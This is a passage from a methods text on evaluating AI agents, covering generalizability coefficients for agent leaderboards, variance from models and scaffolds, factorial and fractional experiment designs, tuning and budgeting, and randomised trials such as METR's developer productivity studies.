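Hardy and colleagues estimated these quantities for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which together cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The table gives their coefficients for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing research results | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
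| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | scientific data analysis | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | software repair | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | competitive programming | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | questions that require tools | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | web research | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
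| Online-Mind2Web | using live websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The coefficient is the squared correlation between test scores and universe scores. If both are normally distributed, a coefficient of 0.841 means that a test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 87% of the time. At 0.148, it does so 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. For two randomly chosen systems, the order is right between 92% and 97% of the time.

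Using unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097, on tau-bench Airline, and by less than 0.01 on four of the nine benchmarks. The coefficients for models match the formula for a single scaffold, so averaging over more scaffolds should raise them. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, the coefficient with unlimited tasks and one scaffold is 0.552, which implies that V(model×scaffold) is about 0.8 times V(model). Averaging over two scaffolds would raise this ceiling to about 0.71.

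These estimates are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and many models ran in just one of them. Only one of the 13 models on USACO ran in both of its scaffolds, and only two of the 24 on SWE-bench Verified Mini ran in more than one. With so little overlap, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions about how large such effects usually are. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree if they ranked the same models on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). These two benchmarks clearly differ, but it is uncertain where most of the others fall between them.

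The scaffolds are also not a random sample. For most benchmarks, the leaderboard used one general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues note that scaffolds are often developed together with the benchmarks that use them. Model rankings might be more similar between two specialised scaffolds, or between two commercial ones.

Like a share of variance, a coefficient depends on which models are tested. Halving V(model) on SWE-bench Verified Mini would lower its coefficient from 0.54 to about 0.37, even with the same test. A benchmark that reliably separated the models of 2025 may be unable to rank the current leaders.

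### How a small share of variance can give a reliable ranking

Models account for a small share of the variation in individual results. In a version of their analysis covering all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues attribute 3.3% of the variance to models, 33% to differences between tasks within a benchmark and 26% to differences between benchmarks. Dan and colleagues found a similar share for models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. These figures seem hard to reconcile with coefficients above 0.9, or with Bulut's finding that models explain most of the differences in ability between submissions.

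A share of variance describes one result, while a coefficient describes an average over many. Suppose that, in one scaffold, agents account for 3% of the variance, task difficulty for 52%, and agents' advantages on particular tasks, together with chance, for 45%. Task difficulty does not affect the ranking, so the coefficient on 10 tasks is 3/(3 + 45/10), or 0.40. On 100 tasks, it is 3/(3 + 45/100), or 0.87. The agents' share is still 3%, but averaging has removed most of the error. Bulut's shares are large because he left out task difficulty and had already averaged over hundreds of tasks.

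Averaging over tasks does not remove variance due to the fit between models and the scaffold. Suppose this fit accounts for 2 of the 45 points. On 100 tasks, the coefficient for ranking models in general is then 3/(3 + 2 + 43/100), or 0.55. For ranking the same models within that scaffold, the 2 points count as real differences, and the coefficient is 5/(5 + 43/100), or 0.92. An effect that is tiny in individual results can therefore limit a conclusion about models in general while barely affecting a conclusion about those models with that scaffold.

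The small share for models is an average that includes tasks nearly every model solves and tasks nearly every model fails. The share would be larger on tasks near the models' limits, so a small average does not mean that the choice of model matters little.

### Pooling benchmarks

A claim that one model is better than another at agent work in general applies across benchmarks, so the benchmark becomes a further facet. Different benchmarks suit different models, and the variance this causes shrinks only as the number of benchmarks grows. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking from a single benchmark has a coefficient of about 0.44 as a guide to models' general ability, and that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75. The chance of correctly ordering two randomly chosen models then rises from about 73% to 83%.

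The projected gain comes from averaging over more benchmarks. On the log-odds scale, the central estimates of the variances are about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model×benchmark, 0.13 for model×scaffold and 0.30 for model×benchmark×scaffold. The terms that depend on individual tasks add only about 0.05 when there are 90 tasks and one scaffold. With all 90 tasks from one benchmark, the coefficient is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.05), or 0.45. With ten tasks from each of nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 are both divided by nine, and the coefficient rises to about 0.72. The 0.13 would remain even with infinitely many benchmarks, so using a single scaffold would still limit the coefficient to about 0.82.

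After removing overlapping benchmarks from their own data, Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled estimates of model ability against four outside benchmarks: a test of function calling, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full SWE-bench Verified and a newer version of tau-bench. On average, the estimates ordered about 89% of model pairs the same way as the outside benchmark, compared with 73% for a simple average of each model's scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the researchers could not rule out on any of the four benchmarks that the simple average did equally well.

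Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark, because it has the most runs and separates models most clearly. Much of its information about differences between models comes from its CORE-Agent scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues later found that GPT-5.4 did far worse in this scaffold than in Codex CLI, so some of the apparent differences between models may reflect how well they work with CORE-Agent. The benchmarks are also only weakly linked, since 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark.

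Pooling results across tasks helps only when the conclusion is meant to apply to an equally broad range of tasks. A ranking that averages in flight booking and competitive programming would be of little use to a firm that wants an agent for software repair, because a model's particular strength in software is part of what the firm wants to measure.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Agents' scores can change under new conditions even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose a company will deploy an agent only if it solves at least 80% of tasks. A harder set of tasks could push every agent below 80% without changing their order. When the conclusion is about the level of agents' scores rather than their ranking, task difficulty and the average effect of scaffolds no longer cancel, so the formula must include them as error.

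In the invented example with variances of 4, 20, 2 and 60, the ranking had a coefficient of 0.67 with 50 tasks and two scaffolds. For scores, the error also includes variance from task difficulty, the scaffolds' average effect and the task×scaffold interaction. If these variances are 50, 3 and 10, the error becomes 70/50 + 5/2 + 70/100, or 4.6, and the coefficient falls to 4/8.6, or 0.47. Hardy and colleagues found scores less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several the reliability of scores stayed near zero however many tasks they assumed. They conclude that the leaderboard's data cannot support a fixed threshold for a model.

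*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a similar difference when it studied how well a subset of tasks predicts an agent's result on the full benchmark, using data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. When the agents ran in new scaffolds, predictions of their scores became less accurate, while predictions of their ranking stayed stable. The study ranked whole agents, each with its own scaffold, so the finding fits the high coefficients for systems. It does not show that models keep their ranking when the scaffold changes.

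### How uncertain a coefficient can be

A generalizability coefficient is an estimate, and it can be imprecise even when it is based on many runs. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The coefficient for ranking models by overall safety was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The benchmarks consist of questions and short requests, so the result does not describe agents that carry out long tasks, but the same estimation problem applies to them.

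The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models. Gringras excluded the sixth, which lacked results on one benchmark. V(model) is the variance of the models' universe scores, and five values give an imprecise estimate of a variance even if each value is exact. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 54 models, as in the leaderboard data, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.5 times. More answers per model would make each score more precise, but the variance would still be estimated from only five models.

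Small changes to the analysis also changed the estimate substantially. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised it to 0.58, and using the data from before any exclusions lowered it to zero. Gringras also included all six models by using a method that can handle missing results, which gave 0.37. The interval included zero every time. A projection to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks gave a coefficient of 0.51, but the projection uses the same uncertain variances.

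A single safety score is a doubtful summary of these data. Differences in how well each model did on each benchmark made up 59% of the variance that entered the calculation. Models also reacted differently to the same scaffold. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and then combines their answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual answers, but that average would badly mislead someone deploying either model with map-reduce.

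The scaffold effect arose because map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so most copies of the model faced an open-ended question. The 0.5% share therefore depends on one of the four conditions having this fault. A different set of scaffolds could have given a much smaller or larger share, and confidence intervals based on resampling the models don't account for this.

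### Operators as a further facet

Stanford AIMS Lab gives a version of the formula in which human raters grade the answers, and operators can take the raters' place. A rater judges finished work while an operator changes it, but the algebra is the same. If *o* operators each use every system on the same *t* tasks, the coefficient for ranking systems is

V(system) / [V(system) + V(system×task)/*t* + V(system×operator)/*o* + V(residual)/(*t* × *o*)]

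V(system×operator) measures how much operators differ in which system suits them. A programmer who writes long, exact instructions might do best with one agent, and a colleague who prefers to correct the work as it proceeds with another. As with scaffolds, adding tasks does not reduce this term. To rank models across scaffolds and operators together, a researcher would add V(model×scaffold)/*s* and the interactions that involve both.

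In an invented example, the variances are 4 for systems, 20 for system×task, 6 for system×operator and 60 for the residual. With 20 tasks and five operators, the coefficient is 4/(4 + 1 + 1.2 + 0.6), or 0.59. Unlimited tasks with the same five operators would raise it to 0.77, and 20 operators on the original 20 tasks would raise it to 0.73.

This version assumes that every operator uses every system, so differences in general skill cancel out. If each system has its own group of operators, the formula needs another error term for these differences, V(operator)/*o*, where *o* is the number of operators per system. In the example, if V(operator) is 10 and each system has five operators, the coefficient falls from 0.59 to 0.45.

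Some evidence suggests that this term could be large. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that people's ability to answer questions with a chat assistant had a variance of 0.58 on the log-odds scale, close to the 0.61 that Hardy and colleagues estimated for differences between models working alone as agents. If both numbers applied to the same evaluation and each model had a single operator, the coefficient could not exceed 0.61/(0.61 + 0.58), or 0.51, even with unlimited tasks. Ten operators per model would raise that limit to 0.91. The two numbers come from different kinds of task and different models, so the calculation shows only that one operator per model could be far too few.

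V(system×operator) is harder to estimate because it requires data from people who each use several agents on comparable tasks. None of the operator studies described earlier collected such data. Unlike a program, a person also remembers a task they have already done, so they cannot attempt it afresh with a second agent.

Simulated users avoid that difficulty because they can start every task with no memory of the last attempt. Testing with many of them would give a precise estimate of how results vary across simulated users. Applying that estimate to people again assumes that the tested cases represent the rest, which is doubtful here because Zhou and colleagues found differences between simulated and real customers.

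## Experiments that separate implementation from task effects

An experimenter can avoid the mixed effects found in leaderboard data by choosing the combinations of model, scaffold and task before running anything.

### Naming the object of measurement

A designer first decides what the result should describe. If it should describe the model rather than a finished system, the experiment needs several scaffolds. The designer must also decide whether the result should apply only to the tasks tested or also to similar ones.

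In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate over a larger population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

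Keller and colleagues demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, which belongs to the same family as the log-odds equations that Bulut and Hardy and colleagues used. On results from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it needs more assumptions about the data, and evaluators can check only some of them. The report's examples are question-answering tests, but evaluators of agents face the same choice between the two kinds of accuracy.

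### Deciding what to hold fixed

The designer then lists everything that could change the result and decides what to vary and what to hold fixed. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials in web portals. Every model attempted every task three times in every scaffold, for a total of 8,025 runs. The researchers held fixed the model files, serving software, context length, one-hour time limit and random seeds. Each scaffold kept its own prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping.

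The scaffold effect in this experiment is therefore the effect of replacing the whole package. To study the parts, Wang and colleagues built their own scaffold and switched off one mechanism at a time. One mechanism summarises old history when the text grows too long for the model. The commercial and open-source scaffolds had summarised history in only 2% to 5% of runs, so switching the mechanism off under the same conditions would have changed little. The researchers lowered the input limit until the mechanism was needed. Switching it off then reduced success on the web-portal tasks by 39 points for one model and 17 for another. Those figures apply under a tight limit, and the effect at the original limit could be close to zero.

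### Crossed and nested designs

A crossed design tests every scaffold on every kind of task. The table shows the invented example from the opening, averaged over trained and untrained operators.

| Crossed | Code repair | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold P | 55% | 35% |
| Scaffold Q | 65% | 35% |

Q leads by 5 points on average. In a nested design, each scaffold attempts only one kind of task.

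| Nested | Code repair | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold P | 55% | not run |
| Scaffold Q | not run | 35% |

P now appears to be 20 points better than Q, although it does not beat Q on either kind of task. The whole gap arises because data analysis is harder, and showing this would require results from the two missing cells.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They ran almost every model on every benchmark, but most scaffolds were specialised for a single benchmark and ran only on that one. A low score on the competitive programming test, for example, could therefore reflect hard problems or a weak scaffold.

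To link some of the benchmarks, the researchers built a general-purpose scaffold and ran it on three of them. The specialised scaffold did better than the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. They also ran two scaffolds on a test that uses live websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. With only one scaffold, the researchers would have missed this interaction between model and scaffold and credited the difference to the models.

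Tasks are unavoidably nested within kinds, because each task belongs to only one kind. A bug repair, for example, can't also be a web search. This nesting doesn't prevent a comparison between kinds if each has enough tasks.

### Repeats, order and versions

Researchers need repeated runs to distinguish an interaction between factors from chance. For each repeat, Wang and colleagues averaged the results within each of four groups of tasks, then split the variance of those averages by source. Models accounted for 58%, scaffolds for 12%, the interaction between models and scaffolds for 12%, and differences between repeats for 18%.

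Part of the interaction's share is also due to chance, which these percentages don't subtract. With three repeats of each of the 25 combinations, the variation between repeats has 50 degrees of freedom, and the interaction in a five-by-five design has 16. Even if there were no real interaction, chance would give it about 16/50 of the repeats' 18%, or 6%. The real interaction is therefore probably about half as large as reported.

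The order of the runs matters because a model can change during an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name. Suppose such a change raises success by 6 points halfway through a study. If all of scaffold P's runs come before scaffold Q's, Q gains a false lead of 6 points. If the designer randomises the order, both scaffolds gain about 3 points and the comparison remains fair. Running small batches that each contain every combination also keeps the comparison fair.

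Records let others check what actually ran. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to save the model version, the provider, the evaluation code version, all settings and the full logs. It formally excludes agent evaluations but notes that many of its practices apply to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers agent systems. For an agent, the record also needs the scaffold version and the limits on time, tokens and memory.

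Logs can reveal faults that a balanced design does not remove. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results of a set of tau-bench runs after discovering that the scaffold's worked examples came from the test. A crossed experiment would have attributed the benefit of the leaked answers to the scaffold.

Logs can also help explain why scores differ between scaffolds. On two groups of medical tasks, Wang and colleagues compared how often agents submitted an answer with how well they did on questions they answered in every scaffold. For a given model, the share of runs with an answer differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 points, while scores on the shared questions usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the scaffold effect on those tasks therefore came from whether agents submitted an answer, and a longer time limit or a reminder to submit might remove that part.

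### Running only some of the combinations

Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors need 32. The alternative with the fewest combinations is to change one factor at a time from a starting point, but this can't reveal interactions. In the eight-cell example, scaffold P on code repair with untrained operators succeeds 50% of the time. Switching to Q raises the rate by 10 points, and keeping P but switching to data analysis lowers it by 20. Adding the two changes predicts 40% for Q on data analysis with untrained operators, but the true rate is 20%.

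A fractional design runs a balanced selection of the combinations. This is half of the eight-cell example:

| Scaffold | Task | Operators | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Code repair | Trained | 60% |
| P | Data analysis | Untrained | 30% |
| Q | Code repair | Untrained | 60% |
| Q | Data analysis | Trained | 50% |

In the partial comparison, scaffold P averages 45% and scaffold Q averages 55%, which gives a scaffold effect of 10 points, but using all eight cells gives an effect of 5 points. The partial comparison looks fair because each scaffold has one cell for each kind of task and one for each kind of operator.

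The extra 5 points come from the interaction between task and training. Averaged over the scaffolds, training adds 10 points on code repair and 20 on data analysis. In this half, trained operators use Q on data analysis, where training helps more, and P on code repair. Half of the 10-point difference is therefore counted in the scaffold effect. The other four cells have the opposite arrangement and give both scaffolds 45%, an estimated scaffold effect of zero. More runs of either half would not correct its error.

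This saving is acceptable when earlier evidence shows that the interaction is small, or when the aim is only to find large effects that a later experiment will check. It is also safer with more factors, because the designer can then confound main effects only with interactions among three or more factors, which are often smaller.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a fractional factorial experiment on an agent that writes input files for a physics simulator. The researchers added up to four aids to Claude Code: a search tool for the documentation, a sheet of common terms, a format checker that the agent could call, and an automatic check when it tried to finish. They ran the eight combinations with an even number of aids. With this design, main effects can be separated from two-way interactions, but the two-way interactions can't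 all be separated from each other. For instance, the interaction between the two checks can't be distinguished from the one between the search tool and the sheet.

On 17 tasks scored from 0 to 1, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037, and no other aid changed it by more than 0.011. Judging by the spread of the three repeats, the search tool's effect is about four times its standard error, while the other effects are close to one standard error. The half-design was therefore enough to identify which aid to drop, but it provides little evidence about which aids work well together. The two mixed interactions summed to only about 0.002, which could mean that both are small or that they cancel out.

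An experiment with five two-level factors can separate all the main effects and two-way interactions from one another using only half of the 32 possible combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used such a design to study how to train small language models, running each of 16 combinations twice. In that design, two-way interactions are confounded only with three-way interactions.

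A designer can ignore interactions between parts of a scaffold for some questions but not for others. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) with a small Llama model. On a question-answering test, adding up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation between combinations and predicted combinations left out of the fit better than an equation with two-way interactions did. Much of this success comes from tools, since combinations with them averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1 and those without averaged 0.043.

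The effect of the other components could depend on the model. Adding reflection to an agent that already had tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212 for the small model and raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 for a larger one. Ten repeats confirmed a drop for the small model, but Liu did not repeat the test of the larger one. All these models are weak by current standards.

Assuming that scaffold and task do not interact is particularly risky. In Gringras's safety data, the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5% of the variance in individual answers, about three times as much as the scaffold's main effect. Leaving an interaction out can also distort the result. When Bulut dropped the pair effect, the scaffold's share of ability variance in the connected core of SWE-bench Verified rose from 14% to 19%.

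### The sample size an interaction needs

Even a fully crossed experiment measures interactions less precisely than main effects. Suppose two scaffolds each attempt two kinds of task, with *n* independent runs in each of the four cells. Write P₁ and P₂ for P's average results on the two kinds of task, and Q₁ and Q₂ for Q's. Then

main effect of scaffold = [(Q₁ − P₁) + (Q₂ − P₂)] / 2

interaction = (Q₂ − P₂) − (Q₁ − P₁)

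If a single run has variance *σ*², each cell's average has variance *σ*²/*n*. Both expressions combine the same four averages, and adding or subtracting independent averages adds their variances, which gives 4*σ*²/*n*. The main effect then divides by 2, which divides the variance by 4. The standard errors are

main effect: *σ*/√*n*

interaction: 2*σ*/√*n*

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Since quadrupling the sample halves a standard error, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. With success rates near 60% and 100 runs in each of four cells, the margin of error is about 10 points for the main effect and 19 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 10 points takes 1,600 runs instead of 400. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect would take 16 times as many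 runs as detecting the main effect.

Running both scaffolds on the same tasks reduces both errors, and the ratio between them then depends on how much each effect varies from task to task. Interactions can remain hard to estimate precisely even in a large experiment. Wang and colleagues found that the best scaffold differed from model to model, but its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task group.

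### One reference scaffold or a tuned one for each model

Evaluators comparing models also have to decide how far to adapt the scaffold to each one. Running every model in a single reference scaffold keeps the prompts, tools and limits equal, so a performance gap can't come from better engineering for one model. Evaluators can also add a new model later without redesigning anything. The results show which model does better under these shared conditions.

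Testing all models under the same conditions may still favour some of them. In the live-website test, using BrowserUse as the reference would have favoured Claude models, while using SeeAct would have favoured OpenAI models.

Tuning a scaffold for each model instead measures how well each model can perform after a given amount of engineering work. This matters in safety tests for dangerous abilities, because a determined user would also tune the scaffold. NAAIMES argues for tuning because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. It advises evaluators always to score outputs the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance.

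Tuning makes the score depend on the tuner as well. If a team spends a week tuning one model and an afternoon tuning another, the gap between the models' scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Giving each model the same number of tuning runs makes the comparison fairer, though one model may still end up closer to its best score than the other.

Tuning can also fit a scaffold to the particular tasks in the test. NAAIMES therefore recommends separate sets of tasks, with a few for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, this split would leave only 10 to 15 for the final result, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of 25 to 30 points. Small agent benchmarks may need extra tasks before anyone can tune on them properly.

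Leaks between the sets are easy to miss. In the simulator experiment, an early version of the sheet of common terms contained the file names of 13 of the 17 tasks that the researchers used to choose between combinations. They then added an automatic check for such names.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by making tuning a factor in the experiment, as Hooker recommended for search algorithms. Suppose model A scores 50% in the reference scaffold and 60% in its tuned one, while model B scores 45% and 65%. A is the better choice for a buyer who will use the reference scaffold unchanged, and B is better for a buyer who will pay for tuning. Running A in B's tuned scaffold as well would show whether that scaffold suits B in particular or is better for both models.

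### Pilot studies and budgets

A pilot study is a small trial that reveals faults and shows where the variation lies, so that the designer can spend the main budget where it reduces error most. In the simplest case, the designer has to choose between new tasks and repeats. The most economical number of runs per task is

√[(run variance / task variance) × (cost of preparing a task / cost of a run)]

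Suppose that in a pilot, tasks account for 70% of the variance and repeated runs for 30%. If preparing a task costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is √((0.30/0.70) × 20), or about three.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested whether a pilot improves how an evaluation budget is allocated on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test for language models. It compared three strategies with equal budgets. One asked each question three times, and another asked as many different questions as possible once each, always with the same prompt. The third began with a pilot of 30 questions. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance in the estimated accuracy, and differences between prompts less than 3%, so this strategy added new questions until it had used all 200 and then tried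 other prompts.

At the larger budgets, the pilot strategy had about half the error of asking each question once, because the once-only strategy could not improve after it ran out of questions. Until that point, both strategies used the budget for new questions, so a pilot would help less on a test with many questions still unasked. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot strategy at every budget.

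When AI judges graded the safety of models' answers, Messing found that differences between judges were the largest source of variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Messing analysed 22,198 agent runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six scaffolds. Scores varied with the fit between model and scaffold, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in one scaffold, this variation alone adds a margin of error of about 10 points to any claim about the models in general. Averaging over four scaffolds would halve that margin. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models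 that were neighbours in the ranking. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals separated none of them.

Hardy and colleagues used existing results instead of a pilot to plan a cheaper version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. They project that using the same number of tasks from each benchmark would rank models about as reliably for $19,000, about 60% less. A plan with 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, with a slightly lower reliability of 0.71.

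A faulty condition in a pilot can lead the designer to misallocate the evaluation budget. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, but counting the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Much of the budget would then have gone to prompts to average out a single mistake. A misconfigured scaffold could distort an agent pilot in the same way, so the designer needs to read the logs before relying on the variance estimates.

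## Trials that separate the agent's effect from the operator's

When people decide whether to use an agent, those who use it may already be faster than the others or have easier work. A randomised trial makes that decision by chance, regardless of their skill, so in a large trial the work done with and without AI will be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from access to AI.

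People are harder to experiment on than software, because they remember what they did, help their colleagues and sometimes refuse to take part.

### Assigning tasks or operators

An experimenter can randomise tasks, so that each operator does some with AI and some without, or randomise operators, so that each works in only one condition. Randomising tasks is usually more precise because it compares each operator's results with and without AI, which cancels out differences in general skill.

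Suppose each operator does *m* tasks, and a share *ρ* of the variance in results comes from differences between operators. Randomising operators then takes 1 + *mρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times as many people as randomising tasks within each operator to reach the same precision. With 16 tasks each and a *ρ* of 0.2, that is five times as many. The advantage of randomising tasks is smaller if AI helps some operators much more than others.

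The drawback of randomising tasks is carry-over, in which work in one condition affects later work in the other. A developer might use an agent on Monday to learn how part of a program works, then fix a bug in that part on Tuesday without AI. The unaided fix takes less time than it otherwise would, so the trial understates the agent's benefit.

Randomising operators prevents this, but people can still share what they got from AI with the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with teammates in that group. Assigning whole teams to one condition avoids the problem but leaves fewer independent units.

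Both methods give people a reason to refuse to take part. Randomising tasks requires everyone to do some work without AI, while randomising operators requires some people to do all of it without AI, which may drive away those who rely on AI most.

Training has to be assigned to operators rather than to individual tasks, because operators retain what they learned. Access to AI can still vary from task to task.

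### Measuring what training adds

To find out how much training improves the use of AI, an experimenter needs four groups. The average scores below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained operators | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Trained operators | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Gain from training | 5 | 18 | |

Training adds 5 points without AI and 18 with it, so 13 points are specific to using AI. The other 5 might come from general problem-solving skills that the course also taught. The last column shows the same 13-point difference, since AI adds 15 points for trained operators and 2 for untrained ones.

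If a trial includes only trained operators, as the second physician trial did, the experimenter sees the 15-point gain but can't tell how much of it came from training. Suppose untrained operators would have scored 40 without AI and 55 with it, which is also a 15-point gain. Training would then have added nothing to the gain, but the trained operators' scores would be the same.

Other incomplete designs also mislead. If everyone has AI and only training varies, the difference is 18 points, 5 of which have nothing to do with AI. If trained operators with AI are compared with untrained operators without it, the difference is 20 points, and a careless reader will credit all of it to AI. Kelly and colleagues warn against combining AI with extra training for this reason.

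The complete design needs many people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each person contributes one score, an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point interaction requires 42 people in each of the four groups, or 168 in all. That is four times as many as it takes to detect a difference of that size between two groups. An experimenter can reduce the number by assigning training to operators and AI to tasks, so that each person's gain from AI is measured against their own unaided work, but this brings back the risk of carry-over.

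### METR's first developer trial

METR's trials with software developers randomised tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as resolving bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.

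When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor offers both a chat assistant and an agent that edits files and runs commands. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

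The forecasts also made the estimate more accurate. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but the coin flips had by chance assigned AI to slightly harder tasks, judging by how long developers expected them to take without it. Adjusting for the forecasts lowered the estimate to 19%.

Defining the tasks before randomization also mattered. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase with AI even when developers don't get more work done. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. Since they also took 19% longer, they wrote about 24% more lines per hour actually worked, which would have made AI appear to increase their productivity.

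The 19% increase in completion time is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers did not use AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. Excluding those tasks would undo the randomisation, because developers probably had reasons for not using AI on them. If being allowed to use AI did not change how long those tasks took, using it lengthened the others by about 23%.

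Developers who needed basic training in Cursor received it. The slowdown was similar for the 44% who had used Cursor before, and it did not clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign experience at random and the groups were small. Knowledge of the task seemed to matter more. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew how to do, and several said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.

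METR's trial of 16 people on mature projects is weak evidence about other developers. The forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their true effects varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. Its 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The post estimates a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown, so METR's result was compatible with AI speeding up many developers even in early 2025.

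### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) why they no longer trusted the trial's results.

The follow-up had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals extend above zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

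The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI, and more of them refused to do half of their work without it. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably also made refusals more common.

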